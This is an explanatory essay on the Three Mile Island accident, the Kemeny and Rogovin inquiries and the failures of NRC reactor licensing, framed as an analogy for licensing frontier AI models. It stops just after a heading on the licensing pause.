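# Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission and the overhaul of a licensing system after an accident

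## Reactor licensing in 1979 and the accident at Three Mile Island

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Under a licensing system, a developer would need government approval before training, running or releasing one. After the first serious accident under such a system, any inquiry would have to judge the officials' methods as well as the developer's, because officials would have examined and approved the model. Nuclear regulators in the United States faced an inquiry of this kind in 1979.

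On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost its cooling water and partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed and inspected civilian reactors since 1975, had issued the reactor, TMI-2, its operating license 13 months earlier. The other reactor, TMI-1, was shut down for refueling and was not damaged. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident as the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though with no detectable health effects. President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's October 1979 report remains a basic source on what happened in the control room.

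### How a reactor got its license

Civilian reactors in the United States were first developed under an agency that both promoted and regulated them. In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a virtual monopoly over nuclear technology. In 1954, worried about British and Soviet progress, Congress opened the field to private companies and told the AEC to encourage commercial reactors and protect the public from their hazards, while continuing to make weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these jobs were incompatible within one agency. AEC officials understood that an accident could set the industry back by years, but they also feared stifling it. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

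The 1954 law set up a two-step licensing process. A utility first applied for a construction permit, submitting a safety analysis of the reactor it proposed to build. Once the plant was finished and the AEC found that it met the safety requirements, the utility received an operating license, which allowed it to load fuel and run the reactor. For the construction permit, the AEC required only "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk. The design could be unfinished, and open technical questions could wait for the second step.

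The AEC had decent reasons for this. It wanted companies to try several reactor designs, and nobody yet knew enough to write standards that would fit them all. So the staff judged each application individually, a panel of outside experts (the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards) reviewed it again, and the commissioners, or later a licensing board, decided. Officials knew it was debatable whether construction should start before they had settled every safety question. The advisory committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment." That same year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The advisory committee had reservations, but the AEC granted the construction permit, and Congress's nuclear oversight committee fought the agency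 over it. Under the two-step system, the owner had also paid for most of the plant by the time the operating license came up for decision, and a refusal would have left that money tied up in a plant it could not run.

By the early 1970s one critic was comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Congress split the agency in 1974, sending research and development to a new energy administration and licensing to the NRC. Independence was only part of the motive. The Arab oil embargo had made the idea urgent, and President Nixon had asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and, presumably, do it faster. When the NRC opened in January 1975, it carried on the licensing and rulemaking of the AEC's regulatory staff, but according to Walker and Wellock, people responsible for developing reactors could no longer easily overrule its judgment on safety.

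Under single-failure analysis, an applicant had to analyze only accidents in which one component or system failed. The review did not cover accidents caused by two unrelated failures at the same time. Equipment labeled "safety-related" received strict review and inspection, while other equipment, including the valve that stuck open at TMI-2, received much less.

A generic issue was a safety problem common to many plants. The NRC could license a plant while such a problem remained open, on the theory that it would eventually settle the matter once for all plants. But the longer it delayed, the more plants went into operation, and the eventual remedy had to be applied to all of them as a backfit, a new safety requirement imposed on a plant that already had its license. The changes then had to be made in buildings full of finished pipework.

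The best-known dispute of this sort concerned emergency core cooling, the pumps that flood a reactor with water if it loses its own. After small-scale experiments went badly, the AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971 that in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate, and some plants faced a cut in power. It then held one hearing for all plants to avoid arguing the same point in every licensing case. The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule changed the interim criteria only a little. Regulators and industry assumed in those years that a reactor would most likely lose its water through the sudden break of a large pipe, and they paid far less attention to smaller leaks.

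The NRC's first year brought conflicting evidence on how far to trust such assumptions. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, looking for air leaks with a lighted candle, set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, because a single fire could reach the wiring of systems meant to back each other up. In October a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a study that the AEC had commissioned. The team estimated the odds of a severe accident using fault trees, which trace how the failures of individual parts could combine into a larger one, and concluded that reactors posed very small risks compared with fires, dam failures or airplane crashes. Critics replied that the team had missed many of the paths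 to a major accident. In January 1979, about ten weeks before the meltdown at TMI-2, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's executive summary.

The licensing system was also busy. In 1979 the country had 72 operating reactors, and another 92 with construction permits were on their way to operating licenses. Most of these pending plants resulted from a rush of orders that began in the mid-1960s. Walker (2004) recounts in *Three Mile Island* that General Electric started the rush in 1963 by selling a complete 515-megawatt plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, knowing that it would probably lose money. The buyer was a subsidiary of General Public Utilities, which would later own Three Mile Island. Westinghouse responded with its own fixed-price offers, and the two manufacturers together lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities also moved to larger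 plants because they expected more power for each dollar of capital.

### The accident

A reactor like TMI-2 has two separate water circuits. In the primary system, water flows past the hot uranium fuel in the core under high pressure, which keeps it from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heats a second, non-nuclear circuit, where water turns to steam and drives a turbine. A tank on the primary system, the pressurizer, keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above a body of water. The pilot-operated relief valve on top of the pressurizer lets steam out when the pressure climbs too high. When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, so the core still needs a steady supply of water to carry it away.

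At about 4 a.m. on Wednesday, March 28, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, so the steam generators could no longer remove heat from the primary system. As designed, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and the relief valve opened as pressure in the primary system rose. Backup feedwater pumps started, but valves on their lines were closed when they should have been open, and no one in the control room noticed for about eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission judged that this lapse had little effect on the outcome, though it gave the operators something else to worry about.

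The relief valve should have closed within seconds, as soon as the pressure came back down, but it stuck open. Its indicator light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

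About two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling pumps came on automatically and began to push roughly 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary system. This equipment, which had taken up 135 days of hearings, worked, but the operators then cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The plant had no gauge for the water level in the pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, assuming that if it held enough water, the core must be covered too. That level was now high and rising. A pressurizer that fills completely loses its steam cushion, and with it the means of controlling pressure, so the operators had been trained to avoid this. They therefore treated a reactor that was short of water as if it had too much. The instruments were little help in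 correcting the mistake. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the system had no way of silencing the unimportant ones.

The crew misread later signs as well. As the pressure fell, the pumps that circulated water through the core began to vibrate, and the operators turned them off to protect them. This stopped the last strong flow of water past the fuel. The water in the reactor vessel boiled away until the upper part of the core was exposed. The fuel overheated, and its zirconium alloy casing reacted with the steam to produce hydrogen. More than two hours passed before anyone recognized the coolant leak and closed a second valve behind the stuck one. The core was damaged beyond repair by the time the staff flooded it with water again.

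About half the core had melted, but nobody knew this in 1979. During the crisis, the company and the NRC were guessing at the state of the fuel, and workers did not lift the top off the pressure vessel until July 1984.

None of the faults was unusual on its own. A jammed relief valve was a minor failure compared with the large pipe break, and similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but no one had passed on the lesson. A combination of faults destroyed the core: the plant lost feedwater, the valve stuck, an indicator light misled the crew, and the crew turned down the emergency cooling. Single-failure analysis did not require applicants to work through such a sequence, so TMI-2 could satisfy the rule and still melt down. The last barrier, the gas-tight containment building around the reactor, stayed intact. Walker and Wellock report that less than 20 of the 66 million curies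 of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped.

### The days that followed

The company and the government spent the next five days trying, mostly in public, to find out how much danger remained. Walker titles each day's chapter with a remark made at the time, such as "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" for Thursday and "Going to Hell in a Handbasket" for Friday.

On Friday, March 30, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent at the plant during a release of gas. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and people in the area receive about 100 to 125 a year from natural sources. Staff at NRC headquarters outside Washington who did not know where the helicopter had taken the reading thought people on the ground were in danger and recommended an evacuation. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, received contradictory advice through the morning. After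 consulting the NRC, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles of the plant to leave.

Hydrogen from the reaction between the fuel casings and the steam had collected in a bubble at the top of the pressure vessel. Engineers first worried that it would interfere with cooling. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then began to worry that the bubble might in time burn or explode and break the vessel open, making a massive release of radiation more likely. Hydrogen needs oxygen to burn, but radiation splits water into both gases, and the fear was that enough oxygen might build up over a period of days.

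The argument was wrong for this reactor, which already held so much hydrogen that any oxygen that formed would have combined with it and turned back into water. The NRC, which had licensed the plant, had made a mistake in chemistry, and news of the possible explosion reached the public before the agency corrected it. The resulting fear dominated the weekend. On Saturday night Harold Denton, the NRC's senior official at the site, told reporters at a press conference with the governor that the bubble might conceivably become a hazard within days but posed no immediate threat. His calm did some good. On Sunday, April 1, after President Carter toured the plant, the NRC concluded that the vessel held too little oxygen for the gas to ignite. The bubble was also shrinking, and the acute phase of the crisis ended.

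About 144,000 people left the area over the five days, according to Walker and Wellock, far more than the governor's advice covered. They left calmly. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, a review of health evidence from several large accidents, reports that 98 percent of them were home within three weeks, and that more than half of the 663,500 people in the wider area never left. The review also notes that hospitals and nursing homes had no effective evacuation plan, a weakness the NRC later tried to address in its emergency-planning rules.

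*The China Syndrome*, a thriller with Jane Fonda about a near meltdown and a utility that covers up bad construction, had opened in more than six hundred theaters on March 16. A physicist in the film says that a melted core could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. The nuclear industry was still sending information packets to news organizations to rebut the film when the real accident began. The film may have primed the public to worry, but residents had reason enough to be alarmed without it, because officials told them that the danger had passed, then that some of them should leave, then that the reactor might explode.

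### The harm

The public's radiation doses were very low. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem above normal background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. A person at the site boundary for the whole accident would have received less than 100 millirem, or at most about a year's worth of natural radiation. Workers received higher doses. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives the highest dose to an emergency worker as 40 millisieverts (4,000 millirem).

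The Kemeny Commission projected from doses like these that the surrounding population would suffer 0.7 extra cancer deaths over the rest of its lifetime. Two million people receiving 1 millirem each have a collective dose of 2,000 rem, so the projection implies roughly one death for every 3,000 rem. This method assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Scientists had disagreed for a decade about how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, so the estimate rests on a contested assumption.

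The figure of 0.7 cancer deaths is an average over the possible outcomes. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare and independent events, converts it into probabilities. The chance of exactly *k* deaths is e^(−0.7) × 0.7^*k* ÷ *k*!. That gives about a 50 percent chance that the accident would cause no cancer deaths, 35 percent that it would cause one, 12 percent for two, and 3 percent for three. The chance of five or more is below one in a thousand.

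No health survey could confirm or refute a projection that small. The commission expected about 325,000 people in the same population to die of cancer for other reasons, and chance alone can change a total that large by several hundred. Even if the true risk per unit of dose were ten times higher, radiation would add only seven deaths to the 325,000. If the dose estimates are right, later studies should find nothing they can trace to radiation. A clear excess of cancer would point to some other cause, or to doses that the official measurements missed.

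Most later studies found little or no effect on physical health. Walker and Wellock report that careful work on the region's population over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. The NRC cites assessments from Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, among others, that found negligible effects on physical health. However, *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* mentions small increases in the risk of lung cancer and leukemia, and more thyroid cancer than expected in the counties that researchers examined, with no established link to the accident. Radiation at the official doses could not produce a pattern like that, but chance, smoking or closer medical attention after a scare could each do so.

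A minority view holds that the official doses are too low. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry*, a 2020 paper, uses biological traces of exposure to argue that some residents received nearly 1,000 millisieverts, about a thousand times the NRC's maximum. It cites hundreds of local people's accounts of reddened skin, hair loss, nausea and vomiting, and research that matched more than a dozen verified medical reports with the weather at the plant. The paper accepts that gamma-ray doses to the population were no larger than a year of natural background, so its case depends on harm that the usual gamma measurements did not capture. The reported symptoms need an explanation, and fear could account for at least the nausea. But doses that high across a large population should have caused many more cancers than two decades of follow-up detected. A few people under a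 narrow plume may have received more than the official maximum, but the evidence makes a hidden public health disaster very unlikely.

The psychological effects are much better established. The Kemeny Commission found that the main health effect of the accident was severe but short-lived mental stress, though it reported only seven months after the accident and could not have observed a longer effect. Walker, who grew up about twenty miles from the plant and later became the NRC's historian, writes that anger, anxiety and uncertainty troubled the local population long after the emergency ended. National opinion also shifted. In one survey after the accident, opponents of building more reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, although most people in the polls did not want to close the plants already running.

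The accident was a financial catastrophe for the plant's owner. The Kemeny Commission first estimated the cost at $1 to $2 billion, with replacement electricity as the largest item, assuming TMI-2 could return to service. It warned that the cost could be much higher if the reactor could not be restarted, and it never was. Workers first entered the reactor building in July 1980 and removed fuel from October 1985 to January 1990. They were still processing the last of 2.23 million gallons of contaminated water in the summer of 1993.

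## What the Kemeny Commission and the other inquiries found about licensing

President Carter created the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the accident and gave it six months. Kemeny was a mathematician, and the other eleven members included a professor of nuclear engineering, a former designer of nuclear weapons, the governor of Arizona, the presidents of the steelworkers' union and the National Audubon Society, a sociologist, and Anne Trunk, who lived in Middletown, near the plant. Congress gave the commission the power to compel testimony. The staff took more than 150 depositions, and witnesses testified under oath. These methods are good for establishing who knew about a problem, when they knew, and what they did about it, but poor for establishing how common the problem is. The commission also looked closely at only one plant, one utility and one reactor manufacturer.

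The commission interpreted its task as explaining the accident and recommending changes, and it took no position on whether the country should continue using nuclear power. Many of its findings about licensing concern faults in how officials divided up their work, and few of those faults were specific to reactors.

### The charge against the NRC

The Kemeny Commission's central finding was that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given "primary consideration" to overall safety. One of the NRC's own commissioners thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry," although Congress had broken up the AEC five years earlier partly to end that promotional role.

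The commission also thought that the NRC's emphasis on formal categories of equipment had led companies to do no more than comply with regulations and to equate compliance with operational safety. It added that rules as voluminous as the NRC's could themselves work against safety. This problem is distinct from officials spending too much of their time approving new plants, although people often merge the two into a complaint about paperwork. The agency can move some officials from approvals to the plants already running, but if companies mistake compliance for safety, more rules will not help and may do harm.

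The commission inferred the NRC's preoccupation from what the agency had left undone. The NRC collected an enormous amount of information on how plants were performing but had no system for searching it for danger signs. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the NRC for this in 1978, but the NRC had done nothing by March 1979. No NRC office was responsible for studying how a plant's major systems affected one another.

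The five commissioners who headed the NRC had isolated themselves even from licensing. They followed strict rules about private contact with the parties so that they could judge cases impartially, but they had delegated most of the judging to an appeal board. They decided about a quarter of the licensing cases themselves, and the Kemeny Commission considered even that figure misleadingly high. One of the five told Congress that they had been too little involved in setting safety policy.

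A more charitable explanation is that the NRC was overloaded, with dozens of plants waiting for operating licenses. An overloaded agency may neglect the same things as one with the wrong priorities, and the commission's evidence does not clearly distinguish between the two. But workload is a poor excuse for gaps in the licensing reviews themselves, where the NRC was supposedly concentrating its effort.

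### Gaps in the review

The utility first decided which parts of the plant were safety-related, and the NRC then approved or changed the list. Neither had precise criteria. The relief valve is the best example of this problem. A block valve sat behind it on the same pipe, and operators could close the block valve from the control room if the relief valve stuck open.

The relief valve was not classed as safety-related because operators could shut the block valve if it failed to close. The block valve was not classed as safety-related either, because its failure would not matter as long as the relief valve closed properly. Each reason was sound alone, but each depended on the other valve working. As a result, neither valve had to meet the NRC's design criteria, have a backup or even be testable, and inspectors ordinarily ignored both.

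Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose the relief valve sticks once in every 50 openings, and the block valve fails to stop the leak once in 1,000. If these failures are independent, one opening in 50,000 leads to an uncontrolled leak. But the crew has to notice the leak before closing the block valve. If they fail to notice in time once in every 10 leaks, the figure rises to about one in 500, a hundred times higher with the same hardware. At TMI-2 the block valve worked when an operator closed it, more than two hours late.

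No office in the NRC specifically examined how people and machines worked together. The Kemeny Commission described a persistent assumption that engineered equipment would keep a plant safe, and a neglect of the people who could defeat that equipment. Officials knew that outdated control rooms could handicap operators in an accident, but kept licensing new plants with similar control rooms.

The commission also criticized single-failure analysis, pointing out that several things went wrong at TMI-2. This is true but slightly misleading, because a stuck relief valve is equivalent to a small leak, and the emergency pumps could have kept up with it if the crew had left them running. An applicant who analyzed every possible pair of equipment failures could still have missed this accident. The applicant would also have had to consider what the operators would do when their instruments gave misleading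 readings.

Better instruments might have helped. The NRC had considered requiring more instruments as early as 1975, but the industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, objected. It argued in part that they would cover "Class 9" accidents, a category so severe that designers did not have to plan for it. On March 28 the control room could not display the full range of temperatures from the sensors in the core, which added to the crew's confusion.

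The NRC did its full safety review for the operating license, when the owner had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The commission thought this could make reviewers reluctant to order major design changes, but it did not identify a change at TMI-2 that officials had refused because of the money.

In 1976, while reviewing the TMI-2 operating license, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant went into commercial operation. The NRC staff labeled this a generic issue, and two years later TMI-2 received its license with the issue unresolved. The committee was in a weak position to insist because its members worked part-time, met about once a month, and relied on the NRC's own staff to follow up their concerns.

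New standards also often did not apply to existing plants. The NRC adopted a stricter review plan in 1975 but exempted plants that already had construction permits by that September, as TMI-2 did. The plan called for more than one kind of signal to seal the containment building automatically. At TMI-2 the building sealed only after the pressure inside exceeded 4 pounds per square inch, several hours into the accident. Roger Mattson, who ran the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, said that a proper look at the individual requirements would probably have led to a backfit. The commission found this to be a real weakness, although the delay in sealing the building had little effect on the small releases of radiation.

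The NRC often licensed plants with safety items still open and left the division that had handled the application to make sure they were resolved. If there were many such items, the division with the expertise to supervise operating reactors could refuse to take over the plant. TMI-2 was still in this "limbo," as the Kemeny Commission called it, 13 months after receiving its license, and neither division was giving it enough attention.

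The inspectors did not make up for this. Shortly before the accident, the main NRC inspector for TMI-2 completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. In a survey the NRC commissioned in 1978, most inspectors called their procedures unclear and short on technical guidance. The GAO reported in early 1979 that when inspectors found violations, the NRC sometimes counted a continuing violation only once, took too long to impose a fine, or cut the fine to spare the company hardship.

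The NRC had also approved the operators, who had scored above the national average on its licensing exams. Nothing suggests that they were unusually careless. But the exams measured how well they had learned a course that covered normal operation much better than serious accidents. The course left out the combination they faced on March 28, when the pressure in the system fell while the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the manufacturer's simulator, where they practiced, could not reproduce it.

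### The missed warnings

Several engineers had already worked out why the pressure reading could fall while the reading for the water level in the pressurizer rose. When steam escapes through a valve at the top of the pressurizer, pressure drops throughout the system. Water near the hot core then starts to boil, and the bubbles push water up into the pressurizer. The gauge on the pressurizer shows a high level even though the system is losing water.

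On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor made by Babcock and Wilcox, which also supplied TMI-2. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so the core had much less heat to shed, and the crew found the leak in about 20 minutes. The fuel was undamaged.

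In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, warned in a memo that the same events at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He urged the company to tell its customers when operators could safely cut the emergency cooling. Another department worried that keeping the pumps on might fill the system completely with water. It referred the question to a manager, but nobody settled it, and the company had sent out no new instructions by the time of the accident at TMI-2.

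More than a year before the accident, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, studied small leaks and concluded that the pressurizer level could mislead operators about how much water covered the core. The Authority, a federal power company, had ordered reactors from Babcock and Wilcox, which received the analysis about eleven months before the accident. The analysis also reached the NRC and the advisory committee, but none of the three alerted the utilities.

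People at several levels of the NRC had also raised the point, but the Kemeny Commission said it "fell between the cracks" of offices that exchanged little information. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, tried for about five months in 1978 and 1979 to get someone to look into what the operators had done at Davis-Besse. He finally bypassed the inspection office and went to two of the NRC's commissioners, who took the matter seriously. They met with him one week before the accident.

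Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock and Wilcox plants before the accident at TMI-2. The manufacturer did not tell its customers about these failures or emphasize them in its training. It may have had a financial reason for keeping quiet, since reporting a safety problem could lead to stricter requirements, and it was often unclear whether the manufacturer or the utility would pay for them.

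Utilities did receive some information about the incident at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. An NRC publication described it under the heading "valve malfunction" but did not mention that the operators had interrupted the emergency cooling. It therefore left out the useful lesson, which was that a trained crew had misunderstood the effects of a jammed valve and that another crew with the same training probably would too.

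### How far the operators were to blame

By May 15, 1979, seven weeks after the accident, the NRC's chairman and its head of reactor regulation had publicly called human error a major factor, according to a GAO review, *NRC's Operator Licensing Program* (1979). In August, the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement published its own investigation, which concluded unequivocally that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant.

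The plant's operating company, Metropolitan Edison, gave a different account in a 15-minute film for tourists, which blamed "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures." Time's *Human error is to blame*, an article on the NRC investigation, suggested that the film might now need editing. The utility had an interest in spreading the blame, but its account was closer to what the Kemeny Commission found.

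The commission replied to the NRC that for more than two hours the operators did not know they were losing coolant, so they did not think the loss-of-coolant procedure applied. It added that the procedure was inconsistent and misleading.

The NRC's investigators had noticed part of the problem, a "mindset" in which the crew wanted to avoid overfilling the system "at almost any cost." In *TMI Lessons*, a long attack on the agency, Jack Devanney objects that the investigators never admit in their 800-page report where this mindset came from. The NRC had approved and required the training that produced it. The investigating office also employed the inspectors who had supervised the plant, and some of its staff had failed to act on Creswell's complaint. Its account of what the operators did may still be accurate, but it was the wrong office to decide how much the operators were to blame.

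The NRC's own advice after the accident shows how difficult some of these decisions were. On April 5 it told operators of Babcock and Wilcox reactors to keep at least two of the main circulation pumps running if the emergency cooling came on. On July 26 it reversed this advice and told them to shut those pumps down. The pumps push water past the fuel, but in a leaking system they can also increase the loss of water. The August investigation still listed the crew's failure to turn the pumps off sooner as a possible violation, although the operators had to decide within minutes, with misleading instruments.

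The NRC also paid for a more independent inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer from outside the agency. Rogovin reported in January 1980 and was at least as hard on the NRC as Kemeny had been. The inquiry found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management more than in equipment, and that the NRC, as then organized, was incapable of running an adequate national safety program. It accepted that the operators had made serious mistakes but attributed much of their confusion to poor training, procedures and control room design. It also warned that such an accident "could happen again" without basic changes in the industry and its regulation.

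GAO (1980) counted at least 20 groups that had looked into the cause of the accident, and decided to assess their work instead of starting another inquiry. Its review, published that September as *Three Mile Island: The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, covered eight investigations. The main inquiries differed little on the basic sequence of events.

The inquiries disagreed mostly about how far back to trace the causes of the accident. The NRC's investigators were right that the core would have survived if the crew had left the pumps alone. The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries also asked why licensed operators had thought that cutting the flow was correct. Their answer is more useful to a regulator, because another crew would have had the same training and instruments. Davis-Besse is good evidence for this, since a crew at another company had made the same mistake there 18 months earlier.

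### Too soft, or the wrong lesson

The commissioners did not agree on everything. The record of a congressional hearing on the report lists a joint supplement by six of them and separate statements by Kemeny and Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona. In other individual statements, Russell Peterson of the Audubon Society expected the complexity of reactors and ordinary human failings to cause a much worse accident somewhere, while Trunk complained that television news had frightened her neighbors by dwelling on what might happen instead of what was happening.

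Outside critics focused on what the commission left out. *a bad year for nuclear power*, an article in the magazine Resources, said that the report was perhaps more notable for what it did not say. The commission had written that improvements would fail if the same organizations carried them out with the same attitudes. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued that the obvious conclusion was to stop licensing until the changes were in place. Most commission members favored some kind of construction moratorium, and Nader blamed Kemeny for not leading them to agree on its terms. Kemeny defended the omission by arguing that regulators would simply declare the conditions met and lift the moratorium. That risk is real, but it applies equally to the changes the commission did recommend.

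Nader also rejected the commission's view that the fundamental problems lay with people and not equipment. He argued that some machines put an unrealistic burden on their operators, and that engineers still had unresolved problems with pipes and emergency cooling. This was partly unfair, because the commission had criticized the control room and the missing instruments at length. Nader had a stronger case when he objected that the commission proposed to reorganize the NRC but neglected both protection for whistleblowers and funding for citizens' groups to take part in licensing cases. Creswell's experience suggests that whistleblower protection mattered. He had to bypass his own office to be heard, and an engineer at a private company could not count on the NRC to listen.

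Devanney thinks the inquiries were honest about the facts but timid about assigning responsibility. The operators lost their licenses and careers for doing what they had been trained to do. Officials and managers who had ignored warnings kept their careers, and the utility's president was moved to a well-paid advisory job. Devanney argues that the Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries both found the NRC a failure, then prescribed more regulators and procedures. He is also skeptical of the proposal to put an engineer with a degree on each shift. Two of the five operators present during the Davis-Besse incident had engineering degrees, but the one who worked out what was happening had only finished high school. That incident is a reason not to expect much from degrees, though it cannot show that they are useless.

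Devanney objects mainly to the idea that an accident like Three Mile Island must never happen. He puts the historical rate at about one release of that size or larger for every 4,000 reactor-years of operation. A world that got all its energy from nuclear power might need 25,000 large reactors, which would mean roughly six such releases a year. Even at one per 17,000 reactor-years, which he considers far too optimistic, there would be more than one a year. He concludes that regulators should stop promising that accidents will not happen, and that builders and owners should bear the full cost when they do. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the plants properly.

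The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good argument against treating very small probabilities as zero. The claim about harm is weaker, because Devanney cites the accidents at Windscale in Britain and Fukushima in Japan as much larger releases without detectable radiation harm to the public, but leaves out Chernobyl, where radioactive iodine caused thousands of thyroid cancers in people exposed as children. Chernobyl was a very different reactor without a comparable containment building, but anyone arguing that large releases in general are tolerable still needs to account for it. Insurance would also do little to deter an accident whose damage exceeded what the owner and insurers could pay.

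Devanney describes a lawsuit in which the utility sought $4 billion from the NRC for failing to warn it about what had happened at Davis-Besse. The NRC rejected the claim, stating that it did not "certify to the industry that the industry's designs and procedures are adequate" to protect the industry's own equipment or operations. The agency was disclaiming a duty to protect the company's property, not its duty to the public, though Devanney takes the statement as an admission that it was not responsible for safety. A court later held that the NRC had discretion over how much information to pass on. The utility, which had needed the NRC's approval to run the plant, could not recover damages for an omission that had helped to destroy it.

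### What one accident can prove

The missed warnings look damning partly because everyone now knows which ones mattered. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a series of events had ended rated that ending as much more predictable than people who did not know. The Kemeny Commission's staff knew about the stuck valve, so they could search backward for every memo that mentioned one. An official in 1978 had to pick out the same memos from a large pile of reports about other faults, most of which never hurt anyone. The commission did not count how many equally urgent warnings turned out to be unimportant, a number one would want before judging how badly the NRC performed.

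Some of the findings hold despite this objection. The circular exemption for the two valves would have been a mistake even if neither had ever failed. Dunn, Michelson and Creswell all raised the problem before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced their analyses.

A single case is much weaker evidence about how often such accidents happen. The NRC's methods applied broadly to all 72 reactors then operating, and only one had melted down in this way, so those methods cannot by themselves explain why it happened at TMI-2. The valve failures are a slightly larger sample: relief valves had stuck open ten times at Babcock and Wilcox plants, including TMI-2, with one meltdown. If each failure had the same independent chance of destroying the core, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would be about 0.3 to 45 percent. Even this range understates the uncertainty,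 because the chance depended heavily on how much power the reactor was producing and how quickly the crew noticed the leak.

The inquiries also had no other NRC for comparison, with the same reactors but better priorities. They could show that a particular practice helped to cause the accident, and reasonably recommend that the NRC end it, but they could not show how much safer the replacement would be. The Kemeny Commission went furthest beyond its evidence when it declared the NRC unable to provide "an acceptable level of safety" with its existing organization, staff and attitudes. It had good evidence of serious faults, but one accident could not establish what level of safety was acceptable. The Commission was more careful about the industry, extending its conclusions to other companies only to the extent that those it had investigated were typical.

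Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote a paper for the commission in 1979, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people manage them. He thought the search for faulty organizations missed this more basic problem. The parts of these technologies interact in complex ways, so small failures can combine in sequences that nobody planned for and operators cannot immediately understand. The technologies are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows quickly from another, with little time to stop and think. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the systems work, not because they happen often.

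Both properties are necessary. A university is complex, with many departments affecting one another in unexpected ways, but a mistake there seldom spreads before someone can correct it. A dam is tightly coupled but comparatively simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, which Perrow thought created a dilemma for its managers. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise, because no one can write a procedure for every combination of failures in a complex system. But they also need to follow strict procedures and obey orders immediately, because a tightly coupled system may leave no time to improvise. An organization cannot fully meet both needs. Extra safety devices help less than one might expect, because each adds parts that can fail or mislead, as the indicator light for the relief valve did. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

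The accident fits much of this description. Failures that looked harmless combined in ways the crew could not see, and the core was exposed within about two hours. But the missed warnings are a problem for the theory, because the sequence had already happened at Davis-Besse and Dunn and Michelson had explained it, so it was not really unforeseeable. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, made this case in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), arguing that ordinary management failures explain the accident better. A clear instruction from the manufacturer to its customers about the emergency pumps would probably have prevented the accident without making the reactor any less complex.

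Perrow's supporters can answer that organizations constantly receive warnings and will always miss some. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), added that people often have reasons to conceal or reinterpret their mistakes, which makes learning harder. The manufacturer's silence about its stuck valves fits that pattern. But this explanation changes the theory considerably, because if accidents happen when companies hide failures and regulators do not read the reports, better incentives and reporting should reduce accidents, even if they never eliminate them. Perrow's stronger claim, that complexity itself limits what management can achieve, needs evidence from more than one plant. The later record of reactors that kept their complicated designs but changed their training and reporting is a much better test of that claim than the TMI-2 accident.

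## The pause in new reactor licenses

While the inquiries were under way, the NRC decided on its own to stop issuing new construction permits and operating licenses. Congress twice voted against imposing a halt, President Carter opposed both proposals, and the Kemeny Commission fell one vote short of recommending a halt. Most reactors that already had operating licenses kept running.

### How the pause began and ended

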